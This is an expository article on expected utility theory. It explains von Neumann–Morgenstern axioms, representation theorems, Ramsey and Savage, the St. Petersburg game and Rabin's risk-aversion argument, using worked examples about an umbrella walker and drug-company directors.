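# Expected utility maximisation and an agent's goals: what consistent preferences do and do not require

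## What does it mean to maximise expected utility?

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose between options when their outcomes are uncertain. Its central rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, the chooser assigns a number to each possible outcome, multiplies it by that outcome's probability, and adds up the products. Economists often use the theory to describe or predict what people do, while philosophers more often discuss it as a standard for what people ought to do.

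On a common view, the rule to maximise expected utility requires only consistent preferences, and anyone who has these and tries to bring about what they prefer already follows it. Although the word "maximise" suggests accumulating something, on this view the rule doesn't specify a quantity such as money, pleasure or the number of lives saved. How far the view is right depends largely on what the theory's terms mean.

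### Outcomes, preferences and lotteries

In this literature, an *agent* is whoever makes the choice, usually a person. An *outcome* is a way things may turn out, in every respect the agent cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the running example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The walker may end up dry with free hands, dry but carrying an umbrella, or wet. These three outcomes cover everything this walker cares about, but someone who minded borrowing the umbrella from a neighbour would need a longer list.

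A *preference* is an agent's comparison of two things, in which one is at least as good as the other. The agent is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other, and otherwise strictly prefers the better one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many economists identify preferences with choices or dispositions to choose, while most philosophers take them to be judgements that explain choices. If preferences are just choices, anyone forced to pick between two options has a preference between them, but if they are judgements, a person may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty.

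A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Leaving the umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 60 per cent is a lottery, with a 0.6 probability of getting wet and a 0.4 probability of staying dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella is also a lottery, in which a single outcome has probability 1. The arithmetic is the same whether the probabilities are the agent's own degrees of confidence or objective chances. The theory requires the agent to have preferences between lotteries as well as between outcomes, because almost every real option is uncertain.

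A *utility function* gives numbers to outcomes so that the lottery the agent prefers always has the higher average. *Expected utility* is that average. For an act A,

EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes o, P is the probability of the outcome if the agent chooses A, and U is the outcome's utility.

Suppose the walker's numbers are 0 for getting wet, 5 for being dry with the umbrella and 10 for being dry without it. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5. Leaving it behind has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the rule favours taking it. If the numbers are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the rule favours leaving it.

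The choice changes because the two sets of numbers place the middle outcome, being dry with an umbrella, at different points between the worst outcome and the best. The first set puts it halfway up and the second puts it a third of the way up. Leaving the umbrella at home gives a 40 per cent chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, so it has a higher expected utility than any middle outcome less than 40 per cent of the way up. A ranking of the outcomes does not show how far up the middle one is.

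The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. If we double each utility in the first set and add 3, the two acts have expected utilities of 13 and 11 instead of 5 and 4, and the same act still ranks higher. Temperature scales are arbitrary in the same way. Temperatures of 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so the second day is not "twice as hot" in any sense that survives the change of scale. For the same reason, we can't meaningfully say that one outcome has twice the utility of another, though we can say that the gap in utility between two outcomes is twice the gap between two others.

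### Two senses of "utility"

Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, used the word "utility" for something quite different. For him, and later for John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, utility was pleasure or happiness, and an act had more utility if it produced more of it. In this older sense, maximising utility is a goal. The economist Peter Hammond, in *Rationality in Economics*, describes how Bentham proposed to maximise pleasure minus pain, added up over everybody, and how theorists up to about the time of Francis Edgeworth in the late nineteenth century kept trying to treat utility as objectively measurable.

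Around the start of the twentieth century, a group of economists stopped trusting measurements of utility. Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" held that only people's choices can support claims about utility, and choices seem to reveal only an order of preference. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for the three drinks fit these choices, and 100, 0 and −8 fit them equally well. In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen rebuilt the theory of consumer demand without measurable utility. They needed only a preference relation, or at most the rate at which a consumer would trade one good for another.

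This worked for shopping, where the theory needs only a ranking of baskets, but not for expected utility. Cramer and Bernoulli had proposed in the early eighteenth century to average utilities instead of sums of money, and such an average is meaningful only if the sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful. An ordinalist could say that the walker ranks dry above wet and free hands above an umbrella, but not whether the walker should take the umbrella when rain is 60 per cent likely.

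In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out that choices under uncertainty reveal more than the order of a person's preferences, which allowed utility to be expressed in numbers again. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version in 1944, in the book on game theory he wrote with Oskar Morgenstern. For example, a person might like Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To find out how Bangkok compares with the other two, we can offer them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until they are indifferent. If they are indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok's utility is 4,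 which is still three quarters of the way up.

The method uses a person's choices among lotteries to work out their utilities. This reverses the usual use of the rule, which starts with utilities and works out which lottery to choose. The method works only for people whose preferences are consistent in certain ways, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem specifies.

The word "utility" has changed its meaning. Bangkok's 3/4 records which risks this person would accept to get to Cardiff. It does not measure how much the person would enjoy Bangkok, though expected enjoyment might well explain the preference. The preference does not have to concern the person's own good either. Somebody who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners has a utility function in this sense, like anybody else. The philosopher John Broome goes further and uses the numbers to represent how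 good outcomes objectively are, regardless of who prefers them, which the formalism also permits.

The two senses of utility differ most when we add across people. Amounts of pleasure, if anyone could measure them, could meaningfully be summed over a population, as Bentham wanted, but indices of preference cannot. Two travellers might give the same answers about Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff even though one would be delighted to visit Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad of three poor options. Both have a utility of 3/4 for Bangkok on the 0-to-1 scale, but we cannot infer from this which of them would gain more from going there.

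### The claim

In 2009 Phil Goetz posted *Average utilitarianism must be correct?* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and, often, artificial intelligence. He argued that anyone who averages utility over possible futures has strong reason to average it over people too. The discussion soon ran into confusion between the two senses of "utility". One participant told Goetz that what the post called utility "would be better described as 'happiness'". Goetz replied that they had already had that discussion and that the distinction between the two was in place.

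Another commenter in the *average utilitarianism must be correct* thread, who admitted to not having done the mathematics, argued that people need more than a ranking of outcomes to choose between actions. If they knew exactly what each action would lead to, they could just pick the one with the best outcome. Because they do not know, they also need to say how much better one outcome is than another. For example, a 0.01 chance of a larger sum is better than a 0.1 chance of a smaller one if the sums are $1 million and $1, but not if they are $2 and $1. The commenter concluded that an agent who wants to make such choices consistently has only one form of decision theory available, which is to assign a number to each outcome and take the action with the highest expected number.

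"Maximise expected utility" means only that a person's preferences ought to be consistent. It does not require anyone to maximise profit, personal happiness or even the number of human lives they save. A person who has consistent preferences and tries as hard as possible to steer the future toward what they prefer is already maximising expected utility. The dollar amounts in the illustration stand in for utility only because the agent happens to value money in proportion to its quantity.

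Hammond gives much the same history of economics as the commenter, but sees a defect in the fact that the theory places so few limits on an agent's goals, which the commenter offers as reassurance. The classical utilitarians expected consumers to maximise one particular thing. Later economists loosened the theory until it allowed almost any ordering of options, so long as behaviour was consistent with that ordering. Hammond concludes that rationality must require more than consistency, since an agent could consistently minimise the very thing it would be rational to maximise.

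The argument in the comment rests on three premises:

1. The agent cares about outcomes.
2. Its preferences are consistent.
3. It acts on those preferences as well as it can.

Any one of these could be false of an agent while the other two were true, so each needs a test of its own.

Someone who refuses to lie whatever the consequences seems to care about what they do, and not (or not only) about how things turn out. This challenges the commenter's view that caring about outcomes is uncontroversial. One can reply that "I told a lie" is itself part of the outcome. But the premise then becomes very hard to violate, and it may no longer have any content.

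"Consistent" has a stronger meaning here than in conversation. Consistent preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Writers on AI often say "coherent" for the same thing. Completeness requires the agent to be able to compare any two options, and the comment shifts slightly on this point. At first, a person's ranking of outcomes may be partial, with some pairs left uncompared, but by the end every outcome has a number. Any two numbers can be compared, so the ranking is no longer partial. Someone who has no view on how literacy compares with longevity fails to satisfy completeness, though they have not obviously contradicted themselves.

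How much we add by assuming that an agent acts on its preferences depends on what preferences are. If they are just choices, an agent can hardly fail to act on them. If they are judgements, an agent could have perfectly consistent preferences and rarely act on them, because it is weak-willed or inattentive, or because the preferences concern things it never tries to influence.

The idea of *steering*, which means choosing actions because they make preferred outcomes more probable, is also somewhat unclear, as Robert Nozick's 1969 discussion of Newcomb's problem shows. A predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time offers an agent a closed box and an open one containing $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to leave the open box, and nothing otherwise. On Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory, the agent's choice counts as evidence about what is in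 the closed box, and leaving the open box has the higher expected utility. Causal decision theorists, who build on a proposal by Leonard Savage, reply that the contents are already settled, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way. Two agents could therefore want the money equally, have equally consistent preferences and try equally hard, yet choose differently. The two versions agree in the umbrella example, because the walker's decision has no bearing on the weather.

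## How do consistent preferences yield a utility function?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem begins with an agent's preferences between lotteries. If these satisfy four axioms, we can give each outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average. Conversely, if such numbers exist, the preferences satisfy the axioms. Decision theorists call the result a *representation theorem*, because it proves that we can represent preferences of a certain kind as maximising some quantity. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, give a formal proof that the axioms are necessary and sufficient.

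Suppose a small drug company's year can end in one of three ways:

- X: $1 million profit and no lives saved
- Y: $0.3 million profit and 50 lives saved
- Z: no profit and 100 lives saved

Four people might run the company, and each cares only about profit and lives. A profit seeker prefers X to Y and Y to Z. A life-saver has the opposite order. A compromiser likes Y best, then X, then Z. A circular director prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The first three have utility functions, provided they are also consistent about gambles, but the circular director does not.

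### Mixing lotteries

In the axioms, p ≿ q means that the agent considers lottery p at least as good as lottery q, p ≻ q means that it strictly prefers p to q, and p ~ q means that it is indifferent between them.

The axioms use only these symbols and one operation, mixing. The mixture αp + (1 − α)r is a lottery in which the agent plays lottery p with probability α and lottery r otherwise. Suppose p is a coin flip between X and Z, and r is Y for certain. Then ½p + ½r is a two-stage gamble in which one coin flip decides whether the agent gets Y or flips again for X or Z. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 1/4 chance of X, 1/2 of Y and 1/4 of Z.

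The theory treats a two-stage gamble as equally good as a one-stage gamble with the same final probabilities. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this as a fifth axiom, the reduction of compound lotteries. Other presentations define a lottery as a list of probabilities, which makes the two gambles the same object. Benja Fallenstein (2012), in *Why you must maximize expected utility*, points out that this assumption is substantial, though authors usually hide it in the definitions. Someone who enjoys the suspense of a second draw violates it, unless the suspense is counted as part of the outcome.

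### The four axioms

*Completeness* requires that for any lotteries p and q, either p ≿ q or q ≿ p, or both. A director who has no view on how a million dollars compares with a hundred lives violates it, because she has no preference between X and Z. This differs from indifference, since an indifferent director would prefer X to Z if X's profit rose by $1,000, while a director with no view may well still have no preference.

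*Transitivity* requires that if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r. The circular director's preferences violate it. Maurice's preferences also appear to violate it, in an example from John Broome that *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses as an exercise. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go to the mountains, because the mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would choose the mountains over staying at home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly.

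*Continuity* requires that if p ≻ q ≻ r, there are probabilities α and β, both strictly between 0 and 1, for which

αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r.

In words, an agent prefers a gamble between p and r to the lottery ranked between them if the chance of r is small enough, however bad r is, and prefers the middle lottery if the chance of p is small enough, however good p is. A director who compares lotteries by average lives saved, and uses average profit only to break ties, violates this condition. Let Y⁺ be an outcome with $1 million profit and 50 lives saved. The director prefers Y⁺ to Y, and Y to X. But any gamble between Y⁺ and X saves fewer than 50 lives on average, so the director prefers Y to the gamble even if the chance of X is one in a trillion.

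The continuity axiom implies that if you prefer $50 to $40, you would accept some tiny probability of dying today to get the larger sum. Some people find this absurd. Fallenstein repeats a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, that people accept such a risk whenever they drive an extra mile to save $10. But Fallenstein regards continuity only as a condition that everyday preferences meet, not as a requirement on every coherent plan.

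*Independence* requires that for any lotteries p, q and r, and any α above 0 and up to 1,

p ≿ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r.

Under the independence axiom, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportions does not change the agent's preference between them. In one of Fallenstein's examples, someone can bet on heads or tails. A correct bet on heads wins $10,000, a correct bet on tails wins $100, and a wrong bet wins $1. There is a 3 per cent chance that the organiser will cancel the game, in which case the bet makes no difference. A person who would bet on heads if the game were certain to go ahead should, by independence, also bet on heads when it might be cancelled.

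A parent with one old car and two children might break the independence axiom. The parent doesn't mind which child gets the car but would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Let p be "the older child gets it" and q "the younger child gets it", with p ~ q. If we mix each of them half and half with q, p becomes the coin toss and q stays as it is. By independence, the parent should be indifferent between the toss and giving the car to the younger child. Fallenstein answers that a parent who cares about tossing the coin should count the toss as part of the outcome.

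The axiom requires α to be above 0 because both mixtures are r when α is 0. They would then always be equally good, and the axiom would imply that every lottery is at least as good as every other. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, a long exposition of the proof, mistakenly allows α to be 0. Parsert's *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem*, a version written for a proof-checking program, excludes 0. As HET Website notes, the four axioms in this form come from a 1967 paper by N. E. Jensen. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own list had no explicit independence axiom.

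### From preferences to numbers

If there are finitely many outcomes, completeness and transitivity let us rank them all, from a best outcome B to a worst outcome W. If the agent is indifferent between B and W, we give every outcome the same utility. Otherwise we set U(B) = 1 and U(W) = 0.

We then need to know how the agent ranks gambles between B and W. Say one gamble gives B with probability 0.7 and another gives it with probability 0.4. We can split both into three parts. With probability 0.4 both give B, and with probability 0.3 both give W. In the remaining 0.3, the 0.7 gamble gives B while the 0.4 gamble gives W. By independence the shared parts make no difference, so the agent prefers the 0.7 gamble. The same reasoning shows that the agent always prefers a higher probability of B.

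Now take an outcome between the best and the worst, such as Y for the profit seeker, who ranks X best and Z worst. We offer them a choice between Y for certain and a gamble that gives X with probability u and Z otherwise. When u is close to 1 they take the gamble, and when u is close to 0 they take Y. By completeness, they prefer one option or are indifferent at every value of u. Because a higher chance of X is always better, they switch only once as u rises.

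Continuity ensures that they are exactly indifferent at the switching point. If they still strictly preferred Y there, they would also prefer Y to a gamble with a slightly higher chance of X, so the switch would have to come at a higher probability. If they strictly preferred the gamble, they would still prefer it with a slightly higher chance of Z, so the switch would have to come at a lower probability. Both cases contradict the assumption that the switch happens at this point.

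An outcome's utility is the probability at which the agent is indifferent. The profit seeker is indifferent between Y and a 30 per cent chance of X with Z otherwise, so Y has a utility of 0.3. The life-saver ranks Z best and X worst, and is indifferent between Y and a 50 per cent chance of Z with X otherwise, so Y has a utility of 0.5. The compromiser ranks Y best and Z worst, and is indifferent between X and a 20 per cent chance of Y with Z otherwise, so X has a utility of 0.2.

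The profit seeker's utility of 0.3 matches the $0.3 million only because of this director's attitude to risk. A more cautious director who also cares only about profit might refuse to give up Y for less than a 60 per cent chance of X. Y would then have a utility of 0.6. Both directors have the same goal and rank the three outcomes in the same order.

The construction relies on preferences between options that the company will probably never face, and some of these options are quite strange. Suppose someone cares about peace in Syria and about being able to play the piano. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* observes that to find their utilities, we might have to ask how they compare peace in Syria with a gamble that gives a 1/4 chance of peace and a 3/4 chance of being able to play the piano. Anyone who really received such an offer would learn a lot about the world from it, so their choice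 might reveal little about the preferences they had before. The textbook therefore distinguishes an agent's present ranking of gambles from what they would choose if offered them, and applies the theorem to the ranking.

### Why averages rank every lottery

So far we have utilities for single outcomes. To extend them to lotteries, we replace each outcome with the gamble between B and W that the agent considers equally good. Suppose a lottery gives outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the outcomes have utilities u₁, u₂ and so on. By independence, the agent is indifferent to each replacement, and by transitivity, to all of them together. The result is a two-stage gamble whose only final prizes are B and W. Reduction turns it into a single gamble, in which the probability of B is

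p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

This sum is the lottery's expected utility. Since the agent always prefers a higher probability of B, they prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Suppose the compromiser must choose between two risky projects. The first gives X with probability 0.6, Y with 0.1 and Z with 0.3. The second gives X with probability 0.1, Y with 0.25 and Z with 0.65. The compromiser values X the same as a 0.2 chance of Y with Z otherwise, so the first project is as good as a 0.22 chance of Y (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1) and the second is as good as a 0.27 chance (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.25). The compromiser should therefore choose the second project, even though it is more than twice as likely to end in Z, the outcome they like least.

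If we offer all three consistent directors a choice between Y for certain and a coin flip between X and Z, they respond differently:

| Director | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Utility of Z | Expected utility of the flip | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit seeker | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | The flip |
| Life-saver | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Indifferent |
| Compromiser | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | Y |

All three maximise expected utility. The axioms do not mention profit or lives, and nothing in the construction favours one director's goal over another's.

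The circular director fails at the first step, because none of the three outcomes is best. Utilities for this director would have to satisfy U(X) > U(Y) > U(Z) > U(X), which no numbers do. Only the combination of the three preferences causes this problem. None of them is odd on its own, since the profit seeker also prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and the life-saver also prefers Z to X.

Agents who violate continuity or independence can still have orderly preferences. The director who uses profit only to break ties can rank every lottery, but needs two numbers for each, average lives and average profit. The parent with the car could give the coin toss a score of 2 and either child getting the car a score of 1. These scores match the parent's ranking, but they are not utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, because the toss scores more than the average of its two results.

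Conversely, an agent who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all the axioms. Completeness and transitivity hold because they hold for numbers. Independence holds because if p's expected utility is at least as high as q's, it remains so after we multiply both by α and add (1 − α) times r's expected utility to each. Continuity holds because we can bring a weighted average of two numbers as close as we like to either one. So an agent who breaks any of the axioms has no utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries as the agent does.

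The proof needs a small change when there are infinitely many outcomes and none is best or worst. The version on HET Website starts with any two lotteries that the agent does not consider equally good, gives the better one a utility of 1 and the other 0, and extends the scale outwards. For the profit seeker, we could keep X at 1 and Z at 0 and add an outcome with $2 million profit and no lives saved. If X is as good as a coin flip between this outcome and Z, the new outcome must have a utility of 2, because half of 2 is 1. If Z is as good as a coin flip between X and a $1 million loss, the loss has a utility of −1.

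Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that they had in effect defined utility as the thing it is legitimate to average. Bernoulli had instead assumed that the worth of money to its owner grows with the logarithm of the sum, and that people average this worth when they gamble. Many other curves would have worked as well as the logarithm, and the usual defence of averaging, that it gives good results over many repetitions, is weak for someone who gambles only once. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 theorem does not rely on the long run, because we choose the utility numbers to fit the preferences.

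This is also why a sensible agent doesn't need to consider the spread of possible utilities as well as the average. Its utilities already reflect any caution it has about money or lives. For the life-saver, Y and the coin flip have the same expected utility, 0.5. A life-saver who preferred Y because it is certain would have demanded more than a 50 per cent chance of Z to give it up, so Y's utility would have been higher than 0.5.

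### What the numbers leave open

We chose 1 and 0 for the best and worst outcomes, but any other two numbers would do, as long as the best outcome gets the higher one. After that we have no more freedom. The compromiser considers X as good as a 20 per cent chance of Y with Z otherwise, so on any scale that works,

[U(X) − U(Z)] / [U(Y) − U(Z)] = 0.2.

Once we have numbers for Y and Z, this equation determines the number for X. So any two utility functions U and V for the same preferences are related by a positive affine transformation, V = aU + b, where a is a positive number.

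For example, multiplying the life-saver's utilities by 100 gives 0, 50 and 100, the numbers of lives saved. Subtracting 100 then gives −100, −50 and 0, which count the people the company fails to save. All three scales give the same choice between any two lotteries. Squaring the original utilities would keep the outcomes in order but change the choice, as with the walker's two sets of numbers, because the coin flip would average 0.5 and Y would have only 0.25.

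Because we can add any constant to all the utilities, their signs have no meaning. Subtracting 0.5 from the profit seeker's utilities gives 0.5 for X, −0.2 for Y and −0.5 for Z. Y now has a negative utility, although the director is just as happy to earn $0.3 million as before. For this reason, Fallenstein warns against drawing a fundamental distinction between positive and negative utilities. Only comparisons between gaps are meaningful. For the profit seeker, the gap between X and Y is always 7/3 of the gap between Y and Z.

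These gaps need not measure amounts of satisfaction. For the cautious profit seeker, going from no profit to $0.3 million adds 0.6 to utility, and going from there to $1 million adds only 0.4. This director may get more pleasure from the first $0.3 million than from the remaining $0.7 million, or may enjoy every dollar equally and simply dislike gambling. Both explanations predict the same choices between lotteries, so we cannot tell from the utilities which is correct.

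The theorem also doesn't let us compare different agents' utilities, such as those of the two travellers with the same utility for Bangkok. Suppose the three consistent directors chose an outcome by adding up their utilities from the table. X would get 1.2, Y 1.8 and Z 1, so Y would win. If we multiply the life-saver's utilities by 10, which changes nobody's preferences, X still gets 1.2 but Y gets 6.3 and Z gets 10, so Z wins.

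Any rule for comparing different people's utilities has to come from outside the axioms. Some people have suggested requiring everybody to use a scale from 0 to 1. If a rich person and a poor person then bet a dollar against each other, and winning and losing the dollar are the only two outcomes on the scale, the dollar would matter equally to both, though most people would say it matters more to the poor person.

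### Where the probabilities come from

The directors knew the probabilities in every gamble, but people seldom do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, understood them as objective chances. If the company's profit depends on whether a regulator approves its drug, there may be no agreed chance of approval to use. Ramsey and Savage each showed how to derive both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences.

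This looks circular at first. An agent may take a bet on the drug because they think approval is likely or because they badly want the prize, and a single choice can't tell us which. Ramsey's solution, which Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, reconstructs in detail, was to begin with something the agent does not care about. Let N be the proposition that the number of stars is even. The profit seeker, who prefers X to Z, can choose between two bets:

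- X if N is true, Z if it is false
- Z if N is true, X if it is false

If the profit seeker is indifferent between the bets, they must think N exactly as likely to be true as false. If they thought N more likely to be true, they would prefer the bet that gives X if N is true. So N works like a fair coin, and we found it without assuming any probabilities.

We can now use this coin to measure utilities. An outcome that is as good as "X if N, Z if not" has a utility halfway between those of X and Z, and by repeating the procedure we can find the quarter points, the eighths and so on. According to Bradley, Ramsey's underlying idea was to use such bets to compare differences in value. If a director prefers the bet to having Y for certain, then for that director the gap between X and Y is larger than the gap between Y and Z. The coin flip in the table was a comparison of this sort.

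Only then do we turn to the regulator. Suppose that the profit seeker is indifferent between Y for certain and a bet that gives X if the regulator approves the drug and Z if not. Their degree of belief in approval is

[U(Y) − U(Z)] / [U(X) − U(Z)] = (0.3 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.3.

If the agent's preferences satisfy Ramsey's axioms, these degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Only one set of degrees of belief fits the agent's preferences, but the zero and unit of the utility scale are still arbitrary.

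The method assumes that the agent ranks bets by expected utility. Bradley defends this assumption because Ramsey's aim was to measure belief, and every measurement relies on some theory of the thing measured. Still, the assumption makes the theorem a weaker argument for the expected utility rule than it might appear. Some of Ramsey's axioms also require suitable propositions and outcomes to exist, including a proposition like N, but an agent who cared about the number of stars would hardly be irrational. Elliott later proposed a representation theorem that doesn't need such propositions, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*.

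Most later decision theory descends from the theorem Savage published in 1954, as Bradley (2014) explains in *Decision Theory: A Formal Philosophical Introduction*. Savage distinguished *states*, the facts that affect how an act turns out, from *consequences*, the things the agent cares about. An act is a rule that assigns a consequence to each state. To find out which of two events an agent thinks more probable, we can attach the same prize to each and see which bet they prefer. Suppose each bet gives the profit seeker X if the event happens and Z otherwise. If they would rather bet on the regulator approving the drug than on a rival firm going bankrupt, they consider approval more likely. Savage's axioms ensure that all such comparisons fit a single set of probabilities, and that the agent ranks acts by their expected utility under those probabilities.

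In return, Savage had to assume more about how states and consequences are related. The agent's act must not influence which state is actual, and a consequence must be equally desirable in every state. An umbrella, for instance, can't be a consequence in this sense, because it is worth more when it rains. Staying dry might be one, but only for someone who values it as much when everyone else is dry as when others get wet.

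## Must the agent pursue profit or its own happiness?

Consistency does not require an agent to pursue money. The life-saver and the compromiser could each direct the drug company consistently, because they have utility functions just as the profit seeker does. It might still be true that agents who care about money should take whichever gamble pays most on average. Mathematicians generally accepted this until the early eighteenth century, when a coin game gave them reason to doubt it.

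### The St. Petersburg game

In the game, Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if this happens on the first throw, two ducats if it happens on the second, four on the third, and so on. The first throw adds ½ × 1 ducat to Paul's average winnings, the second adds ¼ × 2, and the third adds ⅛ × 4. Every throw adds half a ducat, and the number of throws has no limit, so the average is infinite. If Paul valued money in proportion to its quantity, he should give everything he owned for a chance to play. Yet Nicolas Bernoulli, who invented the problem, thought any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell that chance for twenty ducats.

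His cousin Daniel answered him in a paper of 1738, which economists know in English as Bernoulli (1954), *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*. He proposed to average the usefulness of the prizes instead of their amounts. A thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man, so he supposed that a small gain adds utility in proportion to the gain and in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. If wealth is x, this gives

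dU = b dx / x, and therefore U = b log x + a constant,

where b is any positive number. On this scale, going from $50,000 to $100,000 adds as much utility as going from $100,000 to $200,000.

The game then has a modest value, which depends on how rich Paul is. Bernoulli calculated that it is worth two ducats to someone who owns nothing, about three to someone with ten ducats, and about six to someone with a thousand. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician in Geneva, had reached a similar answer ten years earlier. He suggested treating all sums above about 17 million ducats as equally good, or letting utility grow with the square root of money, which makes the game worth a little under three ducats. If the prizes grew fast enough, even the expected logarithm would be infinite, and the same problem arises for any utility function with no upper limit.

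We can see how much difference the logarithm makes in a simpler case. Suppose an agent with $100,000 can bet on a fair coin, gaining $60,000 on heads and losing $50,000 on tails. On average the bet gains $5,000. But the agent will end up with either $160,000 or $50,000, and the expected logarithm of its wealth is

½ log 160,000 + ½ log 50,000 = log √(160,000 × 50,000) ≈ log 89,443.

For an agent with logarithmic utility, the bet is as good as having $89,443 for certain. This is $10,557 less than the agent has now, so it should refuse. If it had $300,000, it would be indifferent, because 360,000 × 250,000 is 300,000 squared. If it had $1 million, it should accept, and would value the bet at about $3,500.

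Economists call an agent *risk-averse* about money if it prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average payout. In expected utility theory, risk aversion comes from the shape of the utility function, where each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. A risk-averse agent can therefore sensibly give up average profit. Bernoulli considers a merchant, Caius, shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles from Amsterdam to St. Petersburg in a season when five ships in a hundred sink. Insurance costs 800 rubles, though the average loss is only 500. Caius should buy it if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and an insurer with more than about 14,243 rubles should sell it. Both then gain in expected utility, although the insurance lowers Caius's average profit by 300 rubles.

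Bernoulli thought the logarithm was roughly right for most people, and concluded that anyone who stakes money at fair odds acts irrationally. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not support this conclusion. An agent that values every dollar equally is consistent, and should accept the bet at $100,000. An agent that likes risk is also consistent. Bernoulli himself mentions a prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs another 2,000 to buy his freedom. If the prisoner cares only about getting out, he should stake everything on a one-in-three chance of doubling his money, even though he would lose about 667 ducats on average.

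### Small bets and large ones

The rule restricts an agent's attitudes to money more once we specify what the outcomes are. If they are levels of total wealth, as Bernoulli assumed, the agent's attitude to small bets limits its possible attitudes to large ones.

Many people would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. A person with logarithmic utility would refuse it only if their total wealth were below $1,100. Bernoulli noticed that when the stakes are tiny compared with a person's fortune, the utility curve is almost straight, so the old rule of averaging the money is approximately right. A person with $100,000 who refuses the bet must therefore have a utility function that bends much more sharply than the logarithm.

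In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved how sharply the utility curve would have to bend. Suppose someone refuses an even chance of gaining $110 or losing $100 at every level of wealth, and that an extra dollar is never worth more to them as they get richer. At any wealth w, the $110 they might gain is worth no more to them than the $100 they might lose. The average dollar between w and w + 110 is therefore worth at most 10/11 of the average dollar between w − 100 and w. So each time wealth rises by $210, the value of an extra dollar falls to at most 10/11 of what it was.

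This decline compounds quickly. If a dollar at the person's present wealth is worth one unit, the next $210 are worth at most 210 units, the $210 after that at most 210 × 10/11, and so on. Even an infinite series of such gains adds up to no more than 210 × 11 = 2,310 units. Each dollar becomes more valuable as the person gets poorer, and a loss of $1,680 takes away at least 2,400 units. This person would therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or gaining any sum, however large.

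Rabin's sharper calculation brings the loss down to $1,000. He also considered people who refuse the small bet only while their wealth is at most $300,000. According to Cox and Sadiraj (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, his figures imply that such a person, with $290,000, would refuse an even chance of losing $20,000 or gaining $160 billion. Hardly anybody would refuse that bet. Rabin and Richard Thaler concluded that people who turn down favourable bets for modest stakes violate expected utility theory, and that economists should stop using the theory to describe behaviour.

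Cox and Sadiraj reply that Rabin's argument refutes only the version of the theory in which outcomes are levels of total wealth, which the axioms do not require. If outcomes are gains and losses, refusing the small bet at every level of wealth constrains only a small part of the utility curve, near zero, and the decline in marginal utility does not compound. They construct a utility function for an agent who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining about $1,700. This version of expected utility theory is compatible even with loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one likes an equal gain.

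This reply keeps the agent consistent, but it has odd consequences. The agent may now choose differently between the same final fortunes, depending on whether it thinks of $100 as already its own. Cox and Sadiraj also point out that an agent who cares only about gains and losses would put the same amount into a risky investment however rich it became, which they find implausible. They prefer a third version, in which each outcome pairs the agent's initial wealth with its gain or loss.

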